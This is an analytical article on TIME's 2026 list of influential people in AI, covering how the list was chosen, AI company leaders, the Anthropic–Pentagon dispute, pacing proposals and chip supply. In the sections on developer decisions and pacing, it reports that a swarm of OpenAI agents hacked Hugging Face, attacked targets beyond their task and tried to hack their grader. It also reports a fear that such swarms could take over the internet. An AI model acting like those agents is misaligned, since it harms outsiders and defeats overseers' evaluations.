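# TIME's 2026 list of the 100 most influential people in AI

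## The list TIME published and how it was made

TIME100 AI is a yearly list of the 100 people whom TIME, the American news magazine, considers the most influential in artificial intelligence. TIME started it in 2023 and publishes it separately from the general TIME100, which covers all fields and comes out each April. The fourth edition appeared on August 27, 2026. The main part is a web page of profiles, TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026). TIME published it with a letter from the editor-in-chief, a magazine cover and a long feature on OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

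*TIME names 100 most influential people in AI for 2026* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, describes a list that includes executives of some of the largest AI companies, researchers, entrepreneurs, policymakers, labor advocates and people from the creative industries. Among them are Elon Musk, Senator Bernie Sanders, the publisher of *The New York Times*, the president of the largest federation of American labor unions, and Paris Hilton. A reader who hopes to learn from the list where influence over AI lies therefore needs to know what TIME means by "influential" and how it chose these hundred people.

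### What came out

The page lists 100 people in 95 entries, of which 91 are for individuals and four are joint. OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman share one entry. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, who co-founded OpenAI's rival Anthropic, share another. The other two joint entries are for Azalia Mirhoseini and Anna Goldie, co-founders of the start-up Ricursive Intelligence, and for Pat Grady and Alfred Lin, the two heads of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

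Judging by the image's file name, the cover TIME (2026) sent out with its press release seems to be for the September 7 print issue. It shows, among others, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose company World Labs works on AI that can understand physical space. Both are named in the headline of 凤凰网's *吴泳铭、李飞飞登《时代》百大AI人物封面，华为何庭波共11位华人上榜* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng that covers the list in some detail.

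TIME published its OpenAI feature a day before the list. *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026) draws on the journalist Alex Heath's long interviews with the company's leaders and presents their vision of its future. The State of AI, a site that comments on the industry, sums up the feature as the story of a bad year in which OpenAI lost executives, had AI agents go out of control, met a public backlash and fell behind Anthropic in valuation. According to 凤凰网, the leaders are optimistic and think they have corrected their mistakes in products and operations. It reports that they want to build leading models, a personal assistant, their own chips, data centers and consumer devices, while giving safety more weight again. No other company on the list got a similar companion piece.

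### Four categories

TIME sorts the honorees into Leaders, Innovators, Shapers and Thinkers. The numbers of people in the table come from 凤凰网, and they match the number of names on TIME's page for Leaders and Innovators. For the numbers of entries, the table counts each joint profile as one entry.

| Category | People | Entries | Some of the people in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 26 | 23 | Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Oracle's Larry Ellison |
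| Innovators | 25 | 24 | Yang Zhilin of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, the actor Ben Affleck |
| Shapers | 25 | 24 | Bernie Sanders, Paris Hilton, Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the UN's telecommunication agency |
| Thinkers | 24 | 24 | The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, the YouTuber Hank Green |

The page does not define the four categories, so readers have to infer their meaning from who is in them. Most Leaders run something large. The Express Tribune describes the Innovators as people who develop new applications of AI and new approaches to it. The Shapers include politicians, campaigners, international officials and investors, who mostly work on AI from outside the laboratories. The Thinkers include scientists and writers. *Time назвал 100 самых влиятельных людей в сфере ИИ*, by Вильтовский for the Russian site Lifehacker, highlights several of them, including Green, Sutskever and the writer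 Andy Masley.

TIME applies its categories loosely. A.G. Sulzberger, publisher of *The New York Times*, is a Leader, though his company builds no AI and is suing OpenAI. Hock Tan, who runs the chip company Broadcom, is also a Leader, but Sanjay Mehrotra, who runs the memory-chip maker Micron, is an Innovator. Moustapha Cissé and Suchi Saria are each founder and chief executive of a health company, but Cissé is a Leader and Saria is an Innovator. Among Anthropic's co-founders, the Amodeis are Leaders and Jack Clark is a Shaper. Nvidia, whose chips most of the industry depends on, has one person on the list, its head of sustainability Josh Parker, who is listed as a Thinker.

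The State of AI usefully observes that the Leaders section is full of people who own physical things, but two of its nine examples, Mehrotra and Andrew Feldman of the chip company Cerebras, are Innovators on TIME's page. The mistake matters little, since the two men control the same factories and designs under either label. It does suggest that the categories are a way of laying out a magazine feature, and that comparing the number of Leaders and Thinkers would be a very poor way to measure power.

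### How TIME chose the hundred

Ayesha Javed, a senior editor at TIME, led the selection. Gizmodo quotes TIME as saying that she "spent months working with TIME journalists and contributors" on it.

The work began with a search for names, in which Javed drew partly on recommendations that TIME had requested from industry figures and experts, according to The State of AI. No published account gives the number of people TIME asked, their identities, or the share of their suggestions that made the list. The remaining names presumably came from TIME's own journalists, who cover the field all year.

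Outside experts recommended candidates, and TIME's editors chose who made the list. The magazine's credits list eight other editors under Javed. TIME does not describe using a panel of judges or a reader poll.

According to TIME's credits, 17 reporters then wrote the profiles. Billy Perrigo, Chris Stokel-Walker and Charlie Campbell together wrote 24 of the 47 entries in the Leaders and Innovators categories, and Campbell wrote six of the nine on executives of companies from China. Javed wrote several herself, including Affleck's. The only entry in those two categories without a reporter's name is the joint one for OpenAI, whose leaders Heath had interviewed for the feature.

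Many of the profiles rest on interviews. Yang told TIME that artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people at every kind of task, was the only thing worth working on in the next decade. Sanders said that the development of superintelligence has to stop. The entry on Yann LeCun, the French-American AI pioneer, contains news of a phone call in which, by LeCun's account, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg tried to talk him out of leaving to start his own company. The State of AI, which is otherwise unenthusiastic about the list, gives TIME full credit for this reporting. The profiles are therefore a decent source on the people in them, but there is much less evidence about how those people were chosen.

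At least some employers of the people listed knew about the list in advance. By lunchtime on the day of publication, the robot maker AgiBot had announced that its founder, Deng Taihua, was on it, and the image library Shutterstock had announced the inclusion of its head of AI and data science, Alessandra Sala. The announcements included executive quotes and photo credits, and The State of AI infers that the companies had finished them the week before and waited for TIME's embargo to lift. The list also has corporate sponsors, but the same article found no sign that they influenced who was chosen.

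TIME does not rank the people on the list. The names are not in alphabetical order, and the order may well be deliberate, since the OpenAI trio comes first, Musk second and the Amodeis third. But TIME does not number the names or say that a higher place means more influence, and it shows no votes or scores. The page also gives no criteria, such as a minimum of money controlled, users reached or laws changed, and press reports on the editor's letter do not mention any.

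Complaints about the list are hard to settle because TIME has never disclosed its standard for inclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang and Lisa Su snubbed by TIME’s 2026 list* objects that Affleck, Sanders and Hilton made the list while the heads of Nvidia and AMD, the two dominant makers of the graphics chips that train AI models, did not. This is a fair point about the chip industry, but nobody outside the magazine can tell whether Javed's team considered Huang and decided he fell short, or left him out to make room for someone else.

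### What the editor-in-chief wrote

Sam Jacobs, TIME's editor-in-chief, comes closest to stating the list's purpose in his letter, *How We Chose the 2026 TIME100 AI*. Jacobs (2026) writes that the fourth edition features "the best new additions to our community of AI leaders". This wording suggests that TIME treats its honorees as a standing group that grows each year, and that it looked for people to add. A famous person missing from the 2026 list may therefore be someone the editors regard as already in the group.

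The list partly supports this. 凤凰网 counts 11 honorees of Chinese origin, nine of them new to TIME100 AI. The exceptions are Fei-Fei Li and Liang Rubo, who runs TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Yet the page opens with Altman and Musk, neither of whom is new. The editors seem to have preferred new people but made exceptions for those too central to the year to leave out.

The year's events also mattered a great deal to the choice. The Express Tribune reports that Jacobs calls the AI landscape "explosive and divisive". Jacobs cites Musk taking a leading AI company public, Dario Amodei clashing with the Pentagon, Ellison racing to build data centers, and Yang's company making Chinese models that have occasionally outperformed advanced American ones. Jacobs also describes a growing coalition of politicians and advocates who warn about where the technology is heading, including Sanders, the union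 leader Liz Shuler and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who co-founded the Creators Coalition on AI.

According to the paraphrase in 凤凰网, TIME settled on the 100 people who best represent the important trends of the year and who are also driving change. A person can meet one of these criteria without the other. Coerte Voorhees, a filmmaker among the Innovators, represents the use of AI in cinema well, whether or not cinema would have gone the same way without him. Someone can also have enormous power without representing a trend, if that power was just as large the year before. Choosing people who represent trends gives a portrait of the year, which suits a news magazine, but the list's title refers to influence. Readers should probably take each name as evidence that TIME saw a story there, and look for separate evidence of how much the person can change.

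### Kinds of influence

TIME does not define influence, and the list is hard to use without a definition. A workable one is the ability to change what AI developers build, how people use it, or on what terms. An AI developer here is a company or institute that trains its own general-purpose models. The list includes people who are influential in several different ways.

The most direct way to influence AI is to run a company that develops it. As chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei helps decide what one of the most capable AI models will be able to do, who may use it and for what. The company's clash with the Pentagon was over one such decision, the use of its tools in war.

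Developers in turn depend on compute, the chips and data-center capacity needed to train and run models, so whoever supplies it can limit what they do. Liang Mong Song is co-chief executive of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The State of AI explains his place on the list by saying that his decisions set a hard limit on the chips China can make. Chinese developers who cannot buy the best foreign chips have to work with what SMIC can make.

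Other honorees influence how AI is used in a particular profession. Winston Weinberg's company, Harvey, sells AI to lawyers, and its clients include more than 75 of the 100 highest-grossing American law firms. The underlying technology would exist without Harvey, but Weinberg affects which legal tasks lawyers give it and what checks they use.

Testing AI models is another source of influence. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, and developers or governments can use the results when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Arvind Raman is director of the standards agency NIST and acting head of its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US federal body that tests AI models. Beth Barnes does similar work outside government at METR, a nonprofit she founded.

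Liz Shuler is president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million workers. Unions can negotiate contract terms on the use of AI at work and press legislators to write rules for it, so she has far more influence over how AI is used than over the models themselves.

Finally, people can influence AI through persuasion, which requires little more than an audience. Paris Hilton is on the list, according to Gizmodo, for her campaign against sexual deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images or videos of real people made without their consent. Very many people hear her when she talks about AI.

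These kinds of influence don't correspond to TIME's four categories. Suppliers are among the Leaders (Tan), the Innovators (Mehrotra) and, if money counts as a supply, the Shapers (Grady and Lin of Sequoia). Some people have more than one kind of influence. Musk runs a developer and has a vast public following. Gordon-Levitt is a celebrity who also leads an organization that presses AI companies on behalf of artists, and whether that counts as bargaining or persuasion is a matter of judgment.

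The State of AI rightly criticizes the single heading "influential" for obscuring the difference between someone like Liang and someone like Hilton. The difference matters in practice. If SMIC cannot make a chip, Chinese developers go without it, regardless of what anyone thinks of Liang, but Hilton's campaign changes AI only when a legislator or a company acts on it.

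## People who run the companies that build AI models

Executives at companies that build AI models can change a model before anyone outside the company uses it. They decide which models to train, when to release them, who gets access and what customers may do with them. Decisions of all four kinds made news in 2026.

### What the head of a developer decides

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, takes so much compute that a company has to choose which projects go ahead. Its leaders can also stop work that has already begun. OpenAI said in August that it had paused AI training for two weeks and was introducing new security protocols, according to an August 18 article on Fortune's *OpenAI* page. It did so because a group of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

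Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to give the US government early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI leads tests of the models' capabilities and security before their public release. GigaLaw mentions no government power to block a release, so the companies' executives presumably still make the final decision on when to release a model.

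They also choose their customers. Fortune reported that OpenAI agreed in late June to stagger the rollout of its most powerful model. A staggered rollout gives some users a model weeks or months before others, which lets the developer look for problems while few people have it.

The people who run these companies also decide what customers may do with their models. On February 26, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for all lawful purposes, and the two have been in court for much of the time since.

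### OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX

TIME's joint entry for OpenAI reflects how the company divides responsibilities. According to 凤凰网, Sam Altman remains chief executive and represents OpenAI publicly, Greg Brockman runs several core businesses, including revenue and product marketing, and Mark Chen oversees the research teams.

The arrangement is fairly new. In May 2025 Altman separated OpenAI's outward-facing work from its research and compute, and hired Fidji Simo, the former head of the delivery company Instacart, to run the outward-facing side. Simo took medical leave in the spring of 2026, according to Fortune's *Fidji Simo*, which may be part of the reason Brockman's job has widened. His job now extends to politics too. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Brockman, not Altman, as OpenAI's executive at a White House meeting in September.

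Chen is much less famous than the other two but may have as much influence on what OpenAI builds. He joined in 2018 and led the team that adapted the transformer, the design behind language models, to images, according to Innovators Under 35's *Mark Chen* (2025). He now estimates that OpenAI is 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence. There is no agreed way to measure that, but a research chief who thinks most of the work is done has good reason to extend current methods rather than look for new ones.

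Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and his sister Daniela is its president. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic passed OpenAI in revenue and valuation over the past year, and Claude Code, its tool for writing and debugging software, drove much of the growth. Their co-founder Jack Clark, whom TIME lists separately, is best known for his work on policy.

Elon Musk merged his AI company xAI into SpaceX in February and took the combined company public in June, in what 凤凰网 calls the largest stock market listing in history. SpaceX then agreed to buy the coding tool Cursor for $60 billion. In August its AI laboratory released Grok 4.6, a model for long tasks carried out by AI agents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, recently ranked the laboratory seventh of nine developers for safety, with a C+. Musk makes the same decisions as Altman and Amodei, but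 he answers to public shareholders who may have bought the stock for the rocket business or the AI business.

Two other honorees hold senior posts at AI developers but do not run them. Lila Ibrahim, chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, is the only person from that laboratory among TIME's Leaders. Demis Hassabis, who heads the laboratory, is not among them. Joëlle Pineau, who used to lead AI research at Meta, is chief AI officer of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses.

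### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War over Claude tested how much control a chief executive has over a model's use. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a small site about AI, takes its account of the events from the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

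Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The department relied on a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which it normally has little reason to use against an American company in a dispute over contract terms.

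Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude, but on September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one, with Judge Henderson dissenting. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in Claude's continued use in its systems.

Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even where nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with a California federal court's decision on a parallel designation. The petition was still pending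 on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The main disagreement is over whether a supplier can be a security risk because it limits what the government may do with its product. An army has reason to worry about a tool whose maker might object to an operation, but it could buy from someone else without applying a formal label that also affects what its contractors can use. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic says the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. That seems a reasonable reading of what happened to Anthropic.

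So far, neither side has been able to force the other to accept its terms. Amodei has kept his limits, and the Pentagon has removed Claude from its systems, which lost him a customer.

### The Chinese developers and open weights

Amodei could refuse because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) private. Several Chinese developers on the list have published the weights of at least some of their models, giving up that kind of control over them. The figures below are from 凤凰网's August 28 report.

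| Honoree | Developer | Models and figures |
|---|---|---|
| Yang Zhilin, co-founder and chief executive | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, with nearly three times as many parameters as the previous version |
| Zhang Peng, chief executive | Zhipu | GLM-5.3, with 88.2 points on the test Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
| Eddie Wu, chief executive | Alibaba | The Qwen3 series, released in 2025 |
| Liang Rubo, co-founder, chairman and chief executive | ByteDance | Seed2.0 and Seed2.1; the assistant Doubao, with 345 million monthly users in March |

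Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents do jobs through a computer's command line. Zhipu, which listed its shares in January, scored about three points higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which 凤凰网 says people generally consider the stronger model. This is one test, and Anthropic has released better models since August, but the result is good evidence that Zhipu was close to the leading American companies on command-line work.

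A developer that keeps its model's weights private runs the model on computers it controls or rents, and customers send requests to it. The developer can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, raise the price or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone with enough hardware can run their own copy, train it further, remove its safeguards or sell access to it. The developer cannot see most of this or take the copies back. It can write restrictions into a license, but to enforce them it has to find the people who break them and take them to court.

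The developer gets adoption in return. Products built on a free model inherit its strengths and gaps, including how well it handles a given language or which subjects it avoids. A good free model also makes it harder for rivals to charge much for a similar one. 凤凰网 credits Wu with making Alibaba a world leader in open-source AI tools, and says the company is now focusing on making money from AI. Wu can keep the weights of future models private if that suits the new strategy, but he cannot take back weights that have already been released.

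Releasing a model's weights can also weaken limits on AI use, including those set by other developers. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the Pentagon could have run the model on its own machines, and Amodei could have objected only by citing the license. According to 凤凰网, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matches Anthropic's Mythos at cybersecurity tasks and at finding software vulnerabilities, for a fifth of the cost. If one developer publishes the weights of a model with such skills, a rival that restricts a comparable model can delay misuse but probably not prevent it.

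Liang Rubo's influence is different because Doubao's users mostly reach ByteDance's models through the company's own app, so it can change how the assistant behaves for hundreds of millions of people at once. Based on the available figures, he probably has more control over everyday use than any of the other three, even if programmers abroad talk more about Kimi and Qwen.

### Founders who bet on other kinds of AI

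Nearly all the developers described so far make large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. Yann LeCun thinks they are making a mistake. He left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, where he is executive chairman. By March he had $1.03 billion in seed funding, according to The State of AI (2026).

LeCun is spending it on world models, AI systems that learn to predict how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A system with a good world model could simulate several plans and choose one before acting. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun told the RAISE conference in July that large language models are a dead end. He compares them with a small child, who learns how objects fall and roll by watching and handling them, long before being able to read. In his view, no amount of extra text will give a language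 model that knowledge, so scaling (making models larger and training them with more data and compute) will never lead to human-level intelligence.

The usual reply is that language models have kept improving where skeptics expected them to stop. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years earlier models could barely write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the software at the leading AI developers. He describes similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics.

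This is strong evidence that language models are not a dead end in practice. It is weaker evidence about human-level intelligence, because people can write down programming and mathematics tasks in full and often check the results by computer. LeCun's argument is mostly about tasks that aren't like this, such as loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen. A fair test would be whether his company can build something that handles physical tasks that language models keep failing at even as they get larger.

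The two sides are also closer in practice than they are in debate. Chen became known for getting the transformer to work with images, and ByteDance pays for research on world models alongside its Seed models. A company can therefore agree with LeCun that world models matter and keep scaling language models.

Fei-Fei Li works on a related problem at World Labs, which she founded in 2024. Its first product, Marble, came out in November 2025 and turns text, pictures or video into virtual worlds like those in a video game. 凤凰网 describes it as closer to a demonstration than something ready for large-scale production. Li's project would be worthwhile even if LeCun is wrong about language models, because designers and robot makers need models of space.

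Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati are both former leaders of OpenAI, where he was co-founder and chief scientist and she was chief technology officer. In 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, where he is chief scientist. The company said at the start that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under that plan it doesn't have to please customers yet, but it still has to please investors. Murati runs Thinking Machines Lab, which focuses more on who gets to shape AI than on creating a new kind of it. The lab's first product, released in October 2025, helps customers adapt open-weight models to their own needs.

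For now, these four founders have much less effect on what people use than Altman or Liang Rubo do. They control money and attract researchers, and one of them may turn out to have been right before others were.

### How free a chief executive is

A chief executive who wants to slow down has to consider rivals that will not. If one developer delays a model for six months to test it, customers can move to a competitor, and another company will still release a model of similar ability at about the time the delayed one was due. Investors add to the pressure, as SpaceX already has public shareholders and OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list.

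In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

Dario Amodei took up the phrase in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for a slowdown. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI now helps build the next AI. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire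 internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about their dangers. Today's models behave badly in ways that researchers can study, so he thinks even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators should confirm that they have, not that training should halt.

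The plan has three steps, and they show fairly well where a chief executive's freedom ends:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this alone in September and has since begun doing it.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.
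- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, which no company can do for them.

Altman and Musk both responded favorably. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. White reported that week in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that policymakers' reactions were more varied.

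In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race, has had two profitable quarters in a row and boasts of a possible $30 trillion market as it prepares to sell shares. A slowdown could suit Anthropic very well because rivals would have less chance to catch up, so Amodei may have an interest in the outcome even if he is entirely sincere.

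Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) partly answered Karpf's worry. It outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits on AI's role in building its successors. One proposal would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Such a law would bind Anthropic as well as its competitors, but a developer that drafts the rules can still favor ones it finds easy to meet.

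LeCun rejects the premise and told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that Amodei is "deluded". The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, so it does not refute him on extinction. But it shows that agents can attack outsiders without being told to, which is reason enough to want better safeguards whatever one thinks about extinction.

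Others want to go further than Amodei. Bernie Sanders, for example, wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Amodei considers a stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. That is itself an argument from competition, so his own proposal leaves the race with those states in place. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

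The American government has mostly pushed for speed. On September 29 President Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms he gave them as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Amodei welcomes the accord because it advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but because it is voluntary, it gives a company little protection against a rival that ignores it.

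Chief executives have real freedom when their company can withstand the consequences alone. OpenAI could withstand a two-week pause, and Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business in a year when its revenue passed OpenAI's. A year-long slowdown is much harder for one company. Lawfare notes that Amodei reserves government intervention for market failures of this kind, where laboratories face a collective action problem.

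Yet the heads of the leading companies also create the pressure they describe. Each better model Anthropic releases gives Altman and Musk another reason not to wait. Amodei argues that Anthropic can move others toward safer practices more effectively if it leads, but he admits that leading speeds up the whole field.

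## People who supply chips, data centers and money

AI developers need computers to train models, and few make their own. Seven of TIME's 26 Leaders work for companies that design AI chips, manufacture them, house them or rent them out. So do two of the Innovators, Sanjay Mehrotra and Andrew Feldman. Two of the Shapers, Pat Grady and Alfred Lin, are investors. The table follows the order of the work, from chip design onward, though several of these companies do more than one job.

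| Stage | What happens | Honorees |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Engineers plan the circuits of an AI processor | Hock Tan (Broadcom), Andrew Feldman (Cerebras), He Tingbo (Huawei) |
| Manufacture | A foundry, a factory that makes other companies' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers | Liang Mong Song (SMIC) |
| Memory | Separate chips hold data and feed it to the processor | Sanjay Mehrotra (Micron) |
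| Data centers | Builders house the chips and provide power and cooling | Larry Ellison (Oracle), Josh Payne (Nscale) |
| Cloud rental | Operators rent out computing by the hour or the decade | Matt Garman (Amazon Web Services), Michael Intrator (CoreWeave) |
| Finance | Investors and lenders pay before any income arrives | Pat Grady and Alfred Lin (Sequoia) |

### Chip design, manufacture and memory

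Most AI runs on graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, which sells much the same chips to everyone. Broadcom instead works with each customer on a chip for that customer's workloads. Its first big AI customer was Google, according to TIME's *Hock Tan* (2026), which began using the resulting chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), in 2015. Google now trains its Gemini models only on TPUs. Gemini is therefore an exception to Tom's Hardware's claim that Nvidia's GPUs power the training of all frontier models, though most developers do depend on them.

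Broadcom's orders from AI companies are the best measure of Tan's influence over chip supply. In April 2026, Google extended its partnership with Broadcom to 2031, Anthropic signed up for several gigawatts' worth of TPUs, and Meta extended its deal for custom chips. In June, OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, a processor it developed with Broadcom. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to exceed $100 billion in 2027, according to Reuters' *Broadcom CEO Hock Tan Projects $100 Billion in Custom AI Chip Sales* (2026). The forecast is Broadcom's own, but it probably reflects real orders, because customers have to commit to custom chips well in advance.

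Feldman's company, Cerebras, is much smaller and makes a more unusual chip. To run a model, a computer has to keep moving data between its memory chips and its logic chips, which slows it down. In 2019 Cerebras built a chip the size of a dinner plate that holds both memory and logic, as TIME explained in 2024. OpenAI has since agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing power from Cerebras through 2028. Cerebras's shares rose almost 70% on their first day of trading in May, according to Fortune's *Innovation* page.

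Broadcom and Nvidia rely on TSMC, which Taipei Times (2024) describes as the world's largest foundry, to make their most advanced chips. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, is not on this year's AI list, although Focus Taiwan's *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei named one of Time magazine's 100 most influential* (2026) reports that he made the general TIME100 in April. The only foundry executive on the AI list is Liang, whose company matters mostly to China.

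Mehrotra's company, Micron, makes high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Data travels a short distance through thousands of connections. This speed matters because a processor that has to wait for data wastes money and power. Business Today (2026) says this memory is becoming more important because advanced AI systems need more capacity and faster data movement. Only Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung make it on a large scale. Fortune reported in July that AI's demand for memory chips had created a $3 trillion group of stocks.

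### The limit on Chinese chips

US export controls restrict both the AI chips that American companies may sell to China and the equipment and design software that a Chinese company would need to make equally good ones. Campbell (2026), in *He Tingbo*, writes that Washington began cutting Huawei off from leading foundries and design tools in 2019. He Tingbo, who has led the company's chip development since 2003, told her staff that the backup chips they had spent years quietly building would all go into service overnight.

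Huawei can design AI chips but relies mostly on one foundry, SMIC, to make them. Liang joined SMIC in 2017 after working at TSMC and Samsung, and 凤凰网 considers narrowing SMIC's gap with the world's best foundries his greatest achievement. He has had to do this without extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns, because their only maker, the Dutch company ASML, is not allowed to sell them to China. SMIC instead uses an older type of machine and prints each fine layer in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the previous one, so the factory finishes fewer wafers and more of their chips fail.

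SMIC's equipment limits China's output of AI chips by reducing both the number of wafers produced and the share of chips that work. The chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. TIME's 2025 list put Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, according to GMT8 Press' *Ren Zhengfei selected for Time's annual list of the 100 most influential* (2025).

Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. It plans a system of 8,192 Ascend 950DT processors and a cluster of more than 520,000 chips, equal to about 64 such systems. This helps more with weak chips than with a chip shortage, because a foundry has to make the extra chips. At 60% of the performance, Huawei needs five chips to do the work of three, before counting the performance lost in connecting them.

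In May 2026 He Tingbo announced a plan for getting around the missing machines. She presented a "Tau (τ) Scaling Law" at an engineering symposium in Shanghai, according to Immediapress' *Huawei He Tingbo Named to TIME'S Fourth Annual List* (2026), a Huawei press release. It is meant to replace Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers have kept up that pace mainly by shrinking the transistors. Huawei wants to keep reducing τ instead, a time constant that measures how quickly a circuit responds to a signal. One of its methods is "logic folding", which seems to mean stacking circuits that would normally lie side by side, so that signals travel less far and more transistors fit into the same area. Huawei expects its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometer process by 2031.

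The "law" is Huawei's target, and nobody can check it yet. A dense chip would not necessarily be a good one, because stacked circuits are hard to cool and a fault in one layer can ruin the rest. TSMC plans to start 1.4-nanometer production in 2028, so even if everything goes well, Huawei would be about three years behind, a smaller gap than today's.

The State of AI finds a hard limit in Liang's decisions. The limit is real for chips, but Zhipu's results on command-line work suggest it is looser for AI models. Engineers can find ways to train a single model with fewer chips, but this is harder when they run many experiments at once or serve hundreds of millions of users, because both require chips in bulk.

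### Data centers and cloud rental

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over a year, that comes to 8.8 terawatt-hours, enough for more than 800,000 American homes.

Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's biggest cloud provider. At the end of 2025, AWS owned 105 data centers in the United States with a capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, more than any other owner, according to Commercial Observer's *Matt Garman* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Matt Garman*, reports that Anthropic will spend more than $100 billion with AWS over a decade for up to five gigawatts of computing. OpenAI has added $100 billion over eight years to its agreement with AWS and will use about two gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's in-house AI chip. Together, the two deals amount to about three times the capacity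 AWS owned in the United States at the end of 2025, so Amazon presumably still has to build most of it. Egypt Independent puts Amazon's expected spending on AI infrastructure this year at $200 billion.

TIME discloses under Garman's profile that it has a content and technology partnership with Amazon. There is no sign that the partnership got him onto the list, and as head of the largest cloud company he would be an obvious choice anyway.

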